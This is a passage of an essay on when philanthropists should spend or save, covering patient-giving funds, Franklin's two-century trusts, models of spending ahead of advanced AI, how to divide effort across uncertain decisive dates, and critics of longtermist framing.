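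Trammell (2020) concluded in *Discounting for patient philanthropists* that, on standard assumptions, patient donors should invest most of their resources in most circumstances. He estimated in an interview that the effective altruism movement was spending about 5 percent of its money a year, which he thought was a little high. He also thought there was perhaps a one in three chance that within five years he would wish he had told people to save less.

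### What can happen to the money

*Reverse engineering the philanthropic discount rate* lists three ways in which savings can become worthless to the donor: an existential catastrophe, seizure by a government or someone else, and value drift, where later trustees spend the money on things the donor would not have wanted. After a quick look at institutions of the past thousand years that had clear aims and were meant to last, Trammell put seizure and drift together at about 0.5 percent a year, a figure he called very tentative.

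At that rate, a fund has about a 37 percent chance of still serving its purpose after 200 years. Its expected growth falls from 17,000-fold to about 6,300-fold, which is still very large. The risk matters far more to a donor who cares about the fund's share of the world economy. If the fund beats economic growth by one percentage point a year, its share rises sevenfold without losses, but only about 2.6-fold in expectation with a 0.5 percent yearly loss. With a 2 percent yearly loss, the expected share falls to about an eighth of its starting level.

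Trammell's historical cases include both kinds of loss. Medieval religious orders that had taken vows of poverty owned palaces two centuries later. Reformers then founded new orders, but the old ones kept the money. In the Islamic world, founders could give property to a waqf, a charitable trust that had to keep to its purpose forever. Waqfs funded projects as large as education across the Ottoman Empire and as small as a single soup kitchen in Palestine. Trammell recalls that they came to own roughly a tenth to a quarter of the economy in Egypt, Persia and the Ottoman Empire. Governments eventually seized many of them, and others did not survive the First World War. The risk of seizure may therefore rise as a fund grows. If so, a seizure rate estimated from small funds is too low for a fund that is meant to become enormous.

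A fund can also fail by following its founder's wishes too closely. ScotsCare, a London charity several centuries old, exists to help poor Scots in the city, and there may no longer be enough of them for it to help. Cecil Rhodes's scholarships originally excluded women. Writing a donor's values into a charter protects those values from wiser future trustees as well as worse ones. MacAskill's argument that later people will know more depends on wiser trustees being free to act on what they know.

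An extinction risk of 1 percent a year that nobody can reduce raises δ by one percentage point, so with η at 1, a fund should spend an additional 1 percent of its assets each year. High risk is a strong reason to spend quickly only if spending can reduce it, because the risk then also makes present spending more influential.

Lock-in works similarly, except that the money may survive and still be useless. Someone who sees an even chance that AI will determine the long-run future within 20 years should add about 3.4 percentage points to δ. With Trammell's 0.5 percent for seizure and drift, the total is about 4 percent a year. Spending at that rate is several times what he would recommend at an ordinary time, but invested money would still grow slightly.

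### Franklin's two centuries

Benjamin Franklin tried something close to this in a 1789 codicil to his will, which left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia to lend at 5 percent to young married craftsmen who had finished their apprenticeships. He calculated that each fund would reach £131,000 after a century. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the rest for another hundred years, after which he expected each fund to hold £4,061,000, or about $18 million at the exchange rate of his day.

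Neither fund came close to the growth Franklin had projected. As factories replaced workshops, fewer craftsmen qualified for the loans, and some borrowers failed to repay. Boston's managers put most of the money into an insurance company, where it grew to about $390,000 in the first century. Philadelphia's fund reached only about $90,000. When the second century ended in 1990, Boston had nearly $5 million and Philadelphia about $2 million.

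The survival of both trusts is encouraging. They lasted through civil war, depressions and two hundred years of city politics, and Boston used its first payment to found a technical school that still exists. But we remember these trusts because they lasted, so they are weak evidence of how often such trusts do. The growth was disappointing. Prices rose about 14-fold over the two centuries, so Boston's fund grew roughly 75-fold in real terms, after paying out most of its value halfway through. In money terms, the fund grew about 1,100-fold while the American economy grew about 30,000-fold, and the fund's share of the economy would have shrunk even without the first payment. A modern fund would buy shares in American industry, which are a better investment than loans to craftsmen, but the gap shows how much a fund's growth depends on investments that the founder has to choose, or let others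 choose, long in advance.

Franklin could also have spent the money on abolition. In the last years of his life he was president of the Pennsylvania Abolition Society, and two months before he died he signed its petition asking Congress to act against slavery. Congress took no action. The £2,000 may well not have helped, but slavery lasted another 75 years in the United States, and the money the trusts paid out in 1890 and 1990 came too late to help end it.

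### A fund for emergencies

The nonprofit Founders Pledge started the Patient Philanthropy Fund in November 2021 with $1 million from early supporters (*Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund*). The fund invests in a low-cost global share index and will make large grants only when its five managers, including Trammell, think they have found an exceptional opportunity. They are prepared to wait decades or centuries.

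Founders Pledge's *What the Patient Philanthropy Fund has achieved in its first three years* (2024) reports that the fund's investments had gained about 30 percent by November 2024 and that nothing had yet justified a large grant. The managers make one small grant each year for practice. Four of these grants totalled about $12,000, and the largest, $5,393 in September 2025, went to METR for its tests of AI systems. The fund now holds about $3.2 million, according to Founders Pledge's *Patient Philanthropy Fund*. In 2024, Founders Pledge hoped the fund would reach $10 million within a couple of years.

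Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate a share of their income, no longer recommends the fund. Giving What We Can's *Founders Pledge* explains that the group now lists only organisations chosen by evaluators it has examined, so the change does not reflect a judgement about waiting to spend. Five years is also far too short to judge a fund meant to last for centuries. It is a more serious problem that the right moment to spend may be hard to recognise. The fund is reserved for "an extraordinary time, need, or opportunity", and people who have waited a long time can always think of a reason to wait longer. Trammell said in 2020 that even COVID-19 was probably not such a moment, since most of the damage would come within a few years and governments would pay to limit it.

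In the forum discussion *Phil Trammell*, he does give a rule for when to start spending. He explains that each extra dollar does less good as a fund grows, so eventually the gain from investing for another year only just balances the risk of losing everything. The fund should then start spending, at a rate that keeps the two in balance. This rule is for a fund that has grown large at an ordinary time, and managers can't use it to judge whether a particular year is extraordinary.

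### What other funders do

The formulas describe a group that decides together, but a single donor adds to what everyone else spends, which can change the answer completely. In Trammell's 2024 model, a patient and an impatient funder support the same cause. In the simplest stable outcome, the impatient funder pays for everything at first, while the patient one invests until the other's money runs out. The patient funder saves because the cause already has plenty of money in the early years.

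Trammell shows that if the patient funder is much smaller than the other, a law forcing it to spend a minimum amount each year would be almost as bad for it as confiscating its whole budget. Under US law, foundations generally have to pay out 5 percent a year, so one earning a 5 percent return doesn't grow. In 2021 two senators proposed new payout rules for donor-advised funds, the accounts in which people set money aside for charity before deciding where to give it.

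The same reasoning can favour spending. In the interview, Trammell suggested that a donor who shares a goal with others should save everything if the group as a whole is spending too fast, and spend everything if it is spending too slowly. A small donor interested in AI should therefore ask how much others will give in ten years, as well as how soon AGI will arrive.

Suppose there is an even chance that the outcome will be settled within ten years, and that invested money grows at 5 percent a year. A dollar saved for ten years would grow to $1.63, but it has an even chance of coming too late, so its expected value is about 81 cents. If total spending on the problem stays the same, waiting is worthwhile if a dollar will do at least 23 percent more good then than now. But if others will be spending five times as much by then, and η is 1, a later dollar would have to be more than six times as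 useful at the same level of spending. Many people who care about AI safety work at Anthropic, so its successful sale of shares in 2026 may well have made donors of that kind rich. If so, money for the problem is scarcer now than it will be, whatever happens to the technology.

### Spending before advanced AI

Trammell has always treated AI as a possible exception. He told his interviewers that if transformative AI is coming soon, donors should not miss a brief and very important opportunity. Those who wait might be too late even if everything goes well, because a world that AI had made rich and safe would need little philanthropy. But he added that AI could also strengthen the case for saving, by raising returns on investment and by helping trusts keep to their founders' aims and protect their property. If transformative AI is more than ten years away, he thought it unclear whether to spend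 immediately or save for a better moment shortly before it arrives.

Several people have modeled this choice. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* finds that donors to AI safety should never spend more than 5 percent of their money a year, even if they expect AGI soon. It says that short timelines may mean spending faster if its model is correct, but adds that the model is not correct.

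Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, tentatively recommended that funders concerned about AI spend faster. They suggested spending at least 5 percent of capital each year, and in some cases up to 35 percent, when the actual rate was at most 3 percent. At 35 percent, half the money would be gone in less than two years. In most cases their best plan did 5 to 15 percent more good than spending only the interest, and a funder could easily lose more than that by choosing a mediocre project.

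Readers of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* questioned some of its assumptions. One thought that a 2 percent yearly discount rate for risks other than AI was far too high. That seems right, since it implies an 87 percent chance of a non-AI catastrophe within a century, whereas Ord puts the risk from all causes at about one in six. A lower rate would slightly weaken the case for spending soon. The same reader found it strange that the heaviest spending came after the most likely date for AGI, and wondered whether this discredited the model.

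Less than three weeks after Cook and Corlouer published their results, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. Its founders were funding one of the largest new grantmakers for work on AI and pandemics, and most of the money they were expected to give disappeared. Like many rich donors, they held their wealth mainly in their own company. The risk of losing everything in a single week should count for more than a yearly rate of 0.5 percent implies, at least until a donor has sold the shares and put the money where they can't take it back.

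By the end of 2024, faster progress in AI had led some supporters of patient giving to reconsider. Founders Pledge acknowledged this, and advised anyone who considered AI more urgent to hedge by also giving to its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, which spends on present dangers. This is reasonable for a donor who is unsure how soon AGI will arrive, since the two-date formula also leads to spending something at both times. But the advice doesn't help them choose how much to give to each fund, and a small donor who believes that others are already saving too much has no reason to hedge.

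Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* argues that the answer depends on the project. Working out in detail how to reduce the risk with existing techniques is most valuable if AGI comes soon. Building a community of AI safety researchers in China looks better if AGI comes later, because the work will take a long time and China's attitude is then more likely to matter. But someone who expects AGI in 2045 can't postpone the Chinese project until 2040. People need years to learn a field and earn the trust of officials, and a fund that has multiplied its money by 2040 can't use it to make up for the lost time. Trammell's interviewers compared such work to constructing a building, where the top floor has to wait for the ones below however much money the owner has.

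Some opportunities, such as the pauses at OpenAI in 2026, appear suddenly and last only a few weeks. A donor can prepare for them without saving for a century. *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* describes a pooled fund run by the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy, which planned to give to groups it investigated in 2026 and said it could respond to urgent requests within days. Money held there for six months earns almost nothing, but it is available when a company has stopped a training run and is still deciding what to change before restarting.

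## Dividing effort when the decisive moment is uncertain

A donor who keeps money ready for an emergency still has to decide which emergencies to prepare for. There may be several branch points, and nobody knows when any of them will come. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives transformative AI an 80 percent chance of arriving between 3 and 100 years from now. No single plan suits all those dates. A new research field will not have produced much if transformative AI arrives in three years, and today's detailed work on one company's models may be useless if it arrives in thirty.

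### Why early dates get extra weight

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued that it can be better to prepare for an early branch point than for one at the most likely date. Everyone who works on a problem over the next fifty years can help prepare for a branch point fifty years away, but only people working now can prepare for one five years away. Much less work will therefore have gone into the early date, and an extra unit of work usually does more good where little has been done.

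He assumes that nobody knows how hard the problem is, even to within a factor of ten. Solving it might take 10 units of work, or 100, or 1,000. If each doubling of the total is about equally likely to be the one that solves it, the chance of success rises with the logarithm of the total. An extra unit of work is then worth an amount proportional to

probability of the date / total work done by then

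Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the branch point comes early, when people will have done 100 units of work, a 50 percent chance that it comes later, after 1,000 units, and a 30 percent chance that it never comes. An extra unit aimed at the early date is worth 0.2/100, or 0.002, and one aimed at the later date is worth 0.5/1,000, or 0.0005. An extra unit is therefore worth four times as much when aimed at the early date, even though that date is less than half as likely. The later date would become the better target only if the probability of the early one fell below 5 percent.

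The formula also shows how to divide a large budget. The first 300 units should all go to the early date, which raises its total to 400 and lowers the value of its next unit to 0.0005, the same as for the later date. Any further units should be split between the two dates. A group with 1,000 units would end up giving 500 to each.

If there are several branch points, the calculation is the same for each, except that a later one counts only if humanity survives the earlier ones. For example, if people have an 80 percent chance of surviving an earlier danger, and a later branch point is 60 percent likely if they do, the later branch point has a probability of 48 percent.

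The fourfold advantage of early work depends on the assumption that value grows with the logarithm of total work, as Cotton-Barratt warns. If the value of an extra unit falls only with the square root of the total, work on the early date is just 1.3 times as valuable. The advantage also depends on the later work happening. If interest in the problem has an even chance of collapsing, the later total might be either 100 or 1,900 units. The average is still 1,000, but with logarithmic value, the expected value of an extra unit depends on the average of 1 divided by the total, as in Mogensen's correction to MacAskill's prior. An extra unit for the later date is then worth 0.0026, slightly more than an extra unit for the early date.

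To apply the argument to AI, Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute to compare AI arriving "soon" (before about 2035) with AI arriving in the following five decades.

| Comparison | Median estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of soon, divided by probability of later | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| How well people can now target work at soon, relative to later | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
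| Total work by the later date, divided by total work by the early one | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |
| Work already done for later, divided by work already done for soon | 3 | 1 to 10 |

Multiplying the first three medians gives an estimate that work on the early date is about three times as valuable as work on a later one. Using the lowest estimates instead makes the figure an eighth, and using the highest makes it about 150.

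The last row belongs to a second calculation, in which work attracts more work. If adding 1 percent to the work done so far also adds 1 percent to all later totals, then the amount of future work no longer matters, only the amount already done. On the median estimates, work on the later date is worth about 1.5 times as much as work on the early one. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two results. The odds have changed since 2015, and AI before 2035 may now be about as likely as AI in the following fifty years. With even odds and his other medians, work on the early date would be worth 15 times as much in the first calculation and 3 times as much in the second. But many more people now work on near-term AI, so the other medians are probably out of date too.

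Forethought's note on short timelines adds that preventing an AI takeover achieves more if the future that follows would be better. It estimates that the future would be about 30 to 50 percent better if AI automates AI research by 2035 than by 2027, mainly because a rapid transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. In the two-date example, this would reduce the early date's advantage from a factor of four to about three. The note expects a transition in 2045 to turn out worse than one in 2035, largely because authoritarian countries would have more influence, but it acknowledges that its ranking of the dates might have been different on another day.

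The paper concludes that experienced researchers who can start immediately should concentrate on early dates. Funders should focus on dates nearer to 2035, since it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a hurry. People who want to improve the future in ways other than preventing a takeover should plan for about 2045, because a takeover would waste their work and, according to the paper, one is less likely if AI develops slowly.

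### What to do early and what to leave

The date of the decisive moment also affects what kind of work is worth doing now. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord argued that it is hard to tell far in advance which work will help. Someone might spend ten years making one kind of AI safer, then discover that another risk was greater, that AI companies would have done the work anyway, or that regulation was the better solution. If she had waited, she would have known more about what to work on. Ord thought such specific research might easily be worth less than a tenth as much now as it would be later.

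Near-sightedness about what would help is a reason to wait only when the branch point is distant. People can already see fairly well what would help if AI arrives in a few years, so Cotton-Barratt counts near-sightedness as a reason to prepare for early dates.

Other work loses value if people put it off. A movement heading in the wrong direction wastes less if it changes course sooner, and people who learn a skill early can use it for longer. Recruits can also find more recruits, so Ord thought an hour of early recruitment could well produce a hundred hours of later work, although a movement that grows too fast may change its values or collapse. Some research also needs an early start because it has to go through a long series of stages, but he was less sure how much this mattered. He found it plausible that an hour spent now on growth or on choosing a direction could produce ten times as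 much value.

Ord's guesses can be applied to the two-date example. If a unit of effort spent on growing the field becomes ten units by the later date but comes too late for the early one, it is worth 0.005. A unit of direct work on the early date is worth 0.002, so the two would be equal if growth produced four units instead of ten. A unit of specific research for the later date, at a tenth of its normal value, is worth only 0.00005. The best plan now is therefore to mix growth for the later date with direct work for the early one, and to do hardly any detailed research for the later date. He allows exceptions, such as early research to find out whether a risk is real or to persuade academics to take it seriously, but that research is valuable mainly for its effect on later work.

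In his Forethought essay, Ord gives examples from his own career. Giving What We Can, which he and MacAskill launched in 2009, now has more than 10,000 members. Ten years ago he didn't know what Allan Dafoe meant by "AI governance", the field Dafoe was trying to found. Hundreds of people now work in it. Ord almost didn't write *The Precipice* because he feared that AGI was too close. These examples are all successes, and the founders of failed organisations have less reason to write about their experience.

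Ord thinks a new book would take about five years to have much effect, and that there is a one in five chance transformative AI will arrive first. That risk lowers the book's expected value by only a fifth, so a quicker project would have to do more than 80 percent as much good to be the better choice. He adds that direct work on AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, which sometimes matters more than the risk of being too late.

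### Four uses of the next unit

Someone with one more unit of effort could aim it at a particular date, spend it on work that would be useful at any date, try to find out when the branch points are, or keep options open. In the two-date example, aiming it at the early date achieves 0.002, so each of the other three options must achieve more than that to be a better choice.

Specific work is best when the date is reasonably likely, few people are preparing for it, and it is clear what would help. But it may be worthless if the decisive moment comes at any other date. Ord told Wiblin in July 2026 that trying to build a European alternative to American AI would be pointless if transformative AI is two years away, but could be the most important thing to do if it is ten years away.

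Work that is useful at either date would be worth 0.002 plus 0.0005, or 0.0025, if it were as effective at each date as work aimed only at that date. It is therefore the better choice if it keeps more than 80 percent of that effectiveness. This threshold falls to half when the two dates look equally attractive. Ord's examples of resources that are useful at either date are money, political influence and people who will argue for the cause. Research aimed at an early date can be flexible too because, as Forethought points out, the researchers can move to other problems if the date passes.

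Suppose research could reveal the true date. An extra unit would be worth 0.01 if the branch point is certain to come early, 0.001 if it is certain to come later, and nothing if it will never come. Weighted by their probabilities, these values average 0.0025, a quarter more than without the research, so it would be worth spending up to a fifth of the budget to learn the date. This limit is low for a perfect answer because people would have prepared for the early date even without the research. If preparing for either date had offered the same expected value, 0.002, knowing the date would have doubled the value of the budget.

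Cook (2022) found a similar pattern in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, which uses an extension of his model with Corlouer. A funder that was almost sure of an AI timeline centred on 2039, then became convinced that one centred on 2027 was right, could do about 40 percent more good by changing its spending to match. Correcting the opposite mistake gained about 20 percent. Adjusting spending after the probability of either timeline shifted by less than 10 percentage points gained almost nothing. These figures depend on Cook's guesses about other parts of the model. They suggest that research into AI timelines is most useful to people who are confident and wrong, although these people are also the least likely to pay for it.

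Keeping options open is most valuable before an irreversible decision. Suppose a permanent agreement on who owns space has a 60 percent chance of being good, worth 1, and a 40 percent chance of doing equal harm. Signing it now is worth 0.2. If ten years of study would show which it is, waiting is worth 0.6, because people would sign only if it were good. The difference of 0.4 is the option value of waiting. Waiting is worse only if the chance of losing the opportunity to sign in the meantime is more than two in three.

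Delaying the decisive moment helps everyone preparing for it. If researchers do 10 units of work a year, delaying the early date by a year raises the work done by then from 100 to 110 units. That is worth 0.2 × ln(1.1), or about 0.019, almost as much as ten extra units. A campaign for such a delay that takes five units of work is worthwhile if its chance of success is slightly better than even.

But other things also change during a delay. Ord favours a moratorium on superintelligence but accepts that it could provoke a backlash, or leave companies waiting just below the limit with growing stocks of computing power, ready to race when the moratorium ends. He thinks a moratorium might also become normal and easier to maintain. Forethought's estimates are little help in judging a deliberate delay, since they concern worlds in which AI arrives late largely because it is hard to build. That difficulty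 would also slow the transition itself, whereas a deliberate delay might not.

Holding money in reserve also keeps options open. In one version of Cook and Corlouer's model, funders recognise that AGI is six months away and spend a tenth of their money in that time. This raises the model's measure of success by 36 percent compared with having no warning. With a year's warning and a fifth of the money spent, the gain is 56 percent. Real funders would have to recognise the warning themselves, and could easily miss it or respond to a false one.

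A group can prepare for several dates even if each member prepares for only one. Ord therefore recommends that people specialise, and worries less about which date any one person chooses than about everyone choosing the same one.

### Missing a branch point or acting on a false one

Both mistakes have costs, and how likely a branch point must be before people act depends on which costs more. If an action gains B at a real branch point and costs C in a false alarm, it is worth taking when the probability that the branch point is real is above

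C / (B + C)

A research grant might do 99 times as much good in a real emergency as it would waste in a false alarm, so it is worth making if the probability of a real emergency is above 1 percent. Giving a government emergency powers might do as much harm in a false alarm as good in a real emergency, so it is worth doing only if the probability is above 50 percent. Agreeing on how likely it is that the decisive moment has come is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for agreeing on what to do.

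Ord expects many government ministers to treat uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive as permission to believe whichever credible date they prefer. He compares them to a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He also thinks waiting for the date to become clear is useless, because it probably won't be clear until transformative AI is upon us, when only crude responses will still be possible.

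Preparing for an unlikely date takes some courage, because the work will probably look like a waste of time. Cotton-Barratt noted that if AI has a 1 percent chance of arriving soon and doesn't, people looking back will usually think the chance was close to zero. It is hard to ask someone to spend twenty years on such work. He suspected that the prospect of looking wrong deterred people from preparing for early dates more than the appeal of concrete, immediate problems attracted them.

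False alarms also make it harder to raise a true one. Suppose that a group issues a public warning whenever it sees a 2 percent chance of a branch point, and that each false alarm halves its audience. The first five warnings have a 90 percent chance of all being false, which would leave only 3 percent of the original audience. Ord expects some of this to happen in 2027, because many people took the *AI 2027* scenario as a prediction, although it was meant as an illustration. Quiet preparation does not lose an audience, so it makes sense to begin it at a much lower probability than a public campaign.

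### Is it harmful to talk about decisive moments?

Some critics object to this way of talking regardless of when the decisive moment is expected. O'Sullivan (2025), a lecturer at University College Cork, calls the discussion of superintelligence "a sophisticated apparatus of power" in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*. He argues that company leaders who warn of catastrophe present themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians, a role that requires huge investment, little regulation and decisions by a few people. He also argues that regulators neglect people whom AI already harms, such as warehouse workers whose movements an algorithm controls. He points out that President Biden's executive order on AI mentioned labour and civil rights but kept its strictest duties for the developers of very large models.

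In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp set out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates how AI affects people's rights. They accept that future people matter and that long-term risks deserve attention. But they think longtermists treat AGI as inevitable, so nobody asks whether to build it. They also think longtermists use numbers that make guesses look like measurements, and they object to letting a tiny chance of affecting countless future people outweigh any present concern, including human rights. If everything depends on the next few years, almost any drastic step that might help can seem justified.

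The criticism that people treat AI as inevitable fits some company leaders better than it fits the writers on timing. Cotton-Barratt's argument is about preparing for dates when AI probably won't arrive, and Ord wants to stop people from building superintelligence. Ord points out that societies have refused to clone humans or to practise the eugenics that many intellectuals once expected, largely because people came to think that doing so was wrong.

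The critics have a better case on precision. Estimates of the value of work on one date relative to work on another range from an eighth to 150 times, which is too wide to treat them as measurements. Cotton-Barratt himself was reluctant to take his results at face value. But governments have to decide how much to spend on each danger even if nobody writes down a probability, and a written estimate at least lets others see which assumption to challenge.

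Human rights can also limit what people may do in an emergency, so that they use expected value only to choose between permissible actions. A donor who chooses one research grant over another violates nobody's rights. The danger of violating rights is much greater when a government or company claims that the emergency exempts it from the ordinary rules.

Many longtermists consider concentrated authority one of the main dangers. Forethought's note estimates a 14 to 25 percent chance, depending on when AI arrives, that fewer than 20 people will control nearly all the world's resources within about a century, even if no AI takes over. On that view, an emergency measure that gives a few people control could itself cause the disaster. But people who recognise a danger can still contribute to it, and a company can use the same fears to argue that it should be the first to build powerful AI. The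 voluntary White House accord gives O'Sullivan some support, since it left the companies largely policing themselves.

Ord also warns companies against giving up their principles to please whoever is in government, and AI safety workers against doing the same to please the leading companies. If transformative AI arrives in the late 2030s, today's leaders may have lost power long before then, in which case the compromise will have gained nothing.

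It is harder to tell whether concern about the far future takes resources away from people whom AI harms today. Besides the executive order, O'Sullivan cites Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce (now part of the AI Security Institute), which he describes as focused on extreme, hypothetical risks. Müller and Spielkamp cite $336 million that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research. These examples show that long-term risks attract money and official attention, but not how much of either would otherwise have gone to present harms. The critics are right, though, that the arithmetic favors long-term risks. The donor in the earlier example expected to save 400 times as many lives by reducing extinction risk as by buying malaria nets. Someone who trusted those figures would choose the nets only after returns to reducing the risk had fallen 400-fold.

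Such a donor might still support some of AlgorithmWatch's work for the sake of the future. Müller and Spielkamp want to leave behind institutions that can cope with whatever happens. A legislature that can investigate AI companies and enforce rules against them would be useful whether the decisive moment came in 2028 or 2045, so people can start building one without knowing the date.
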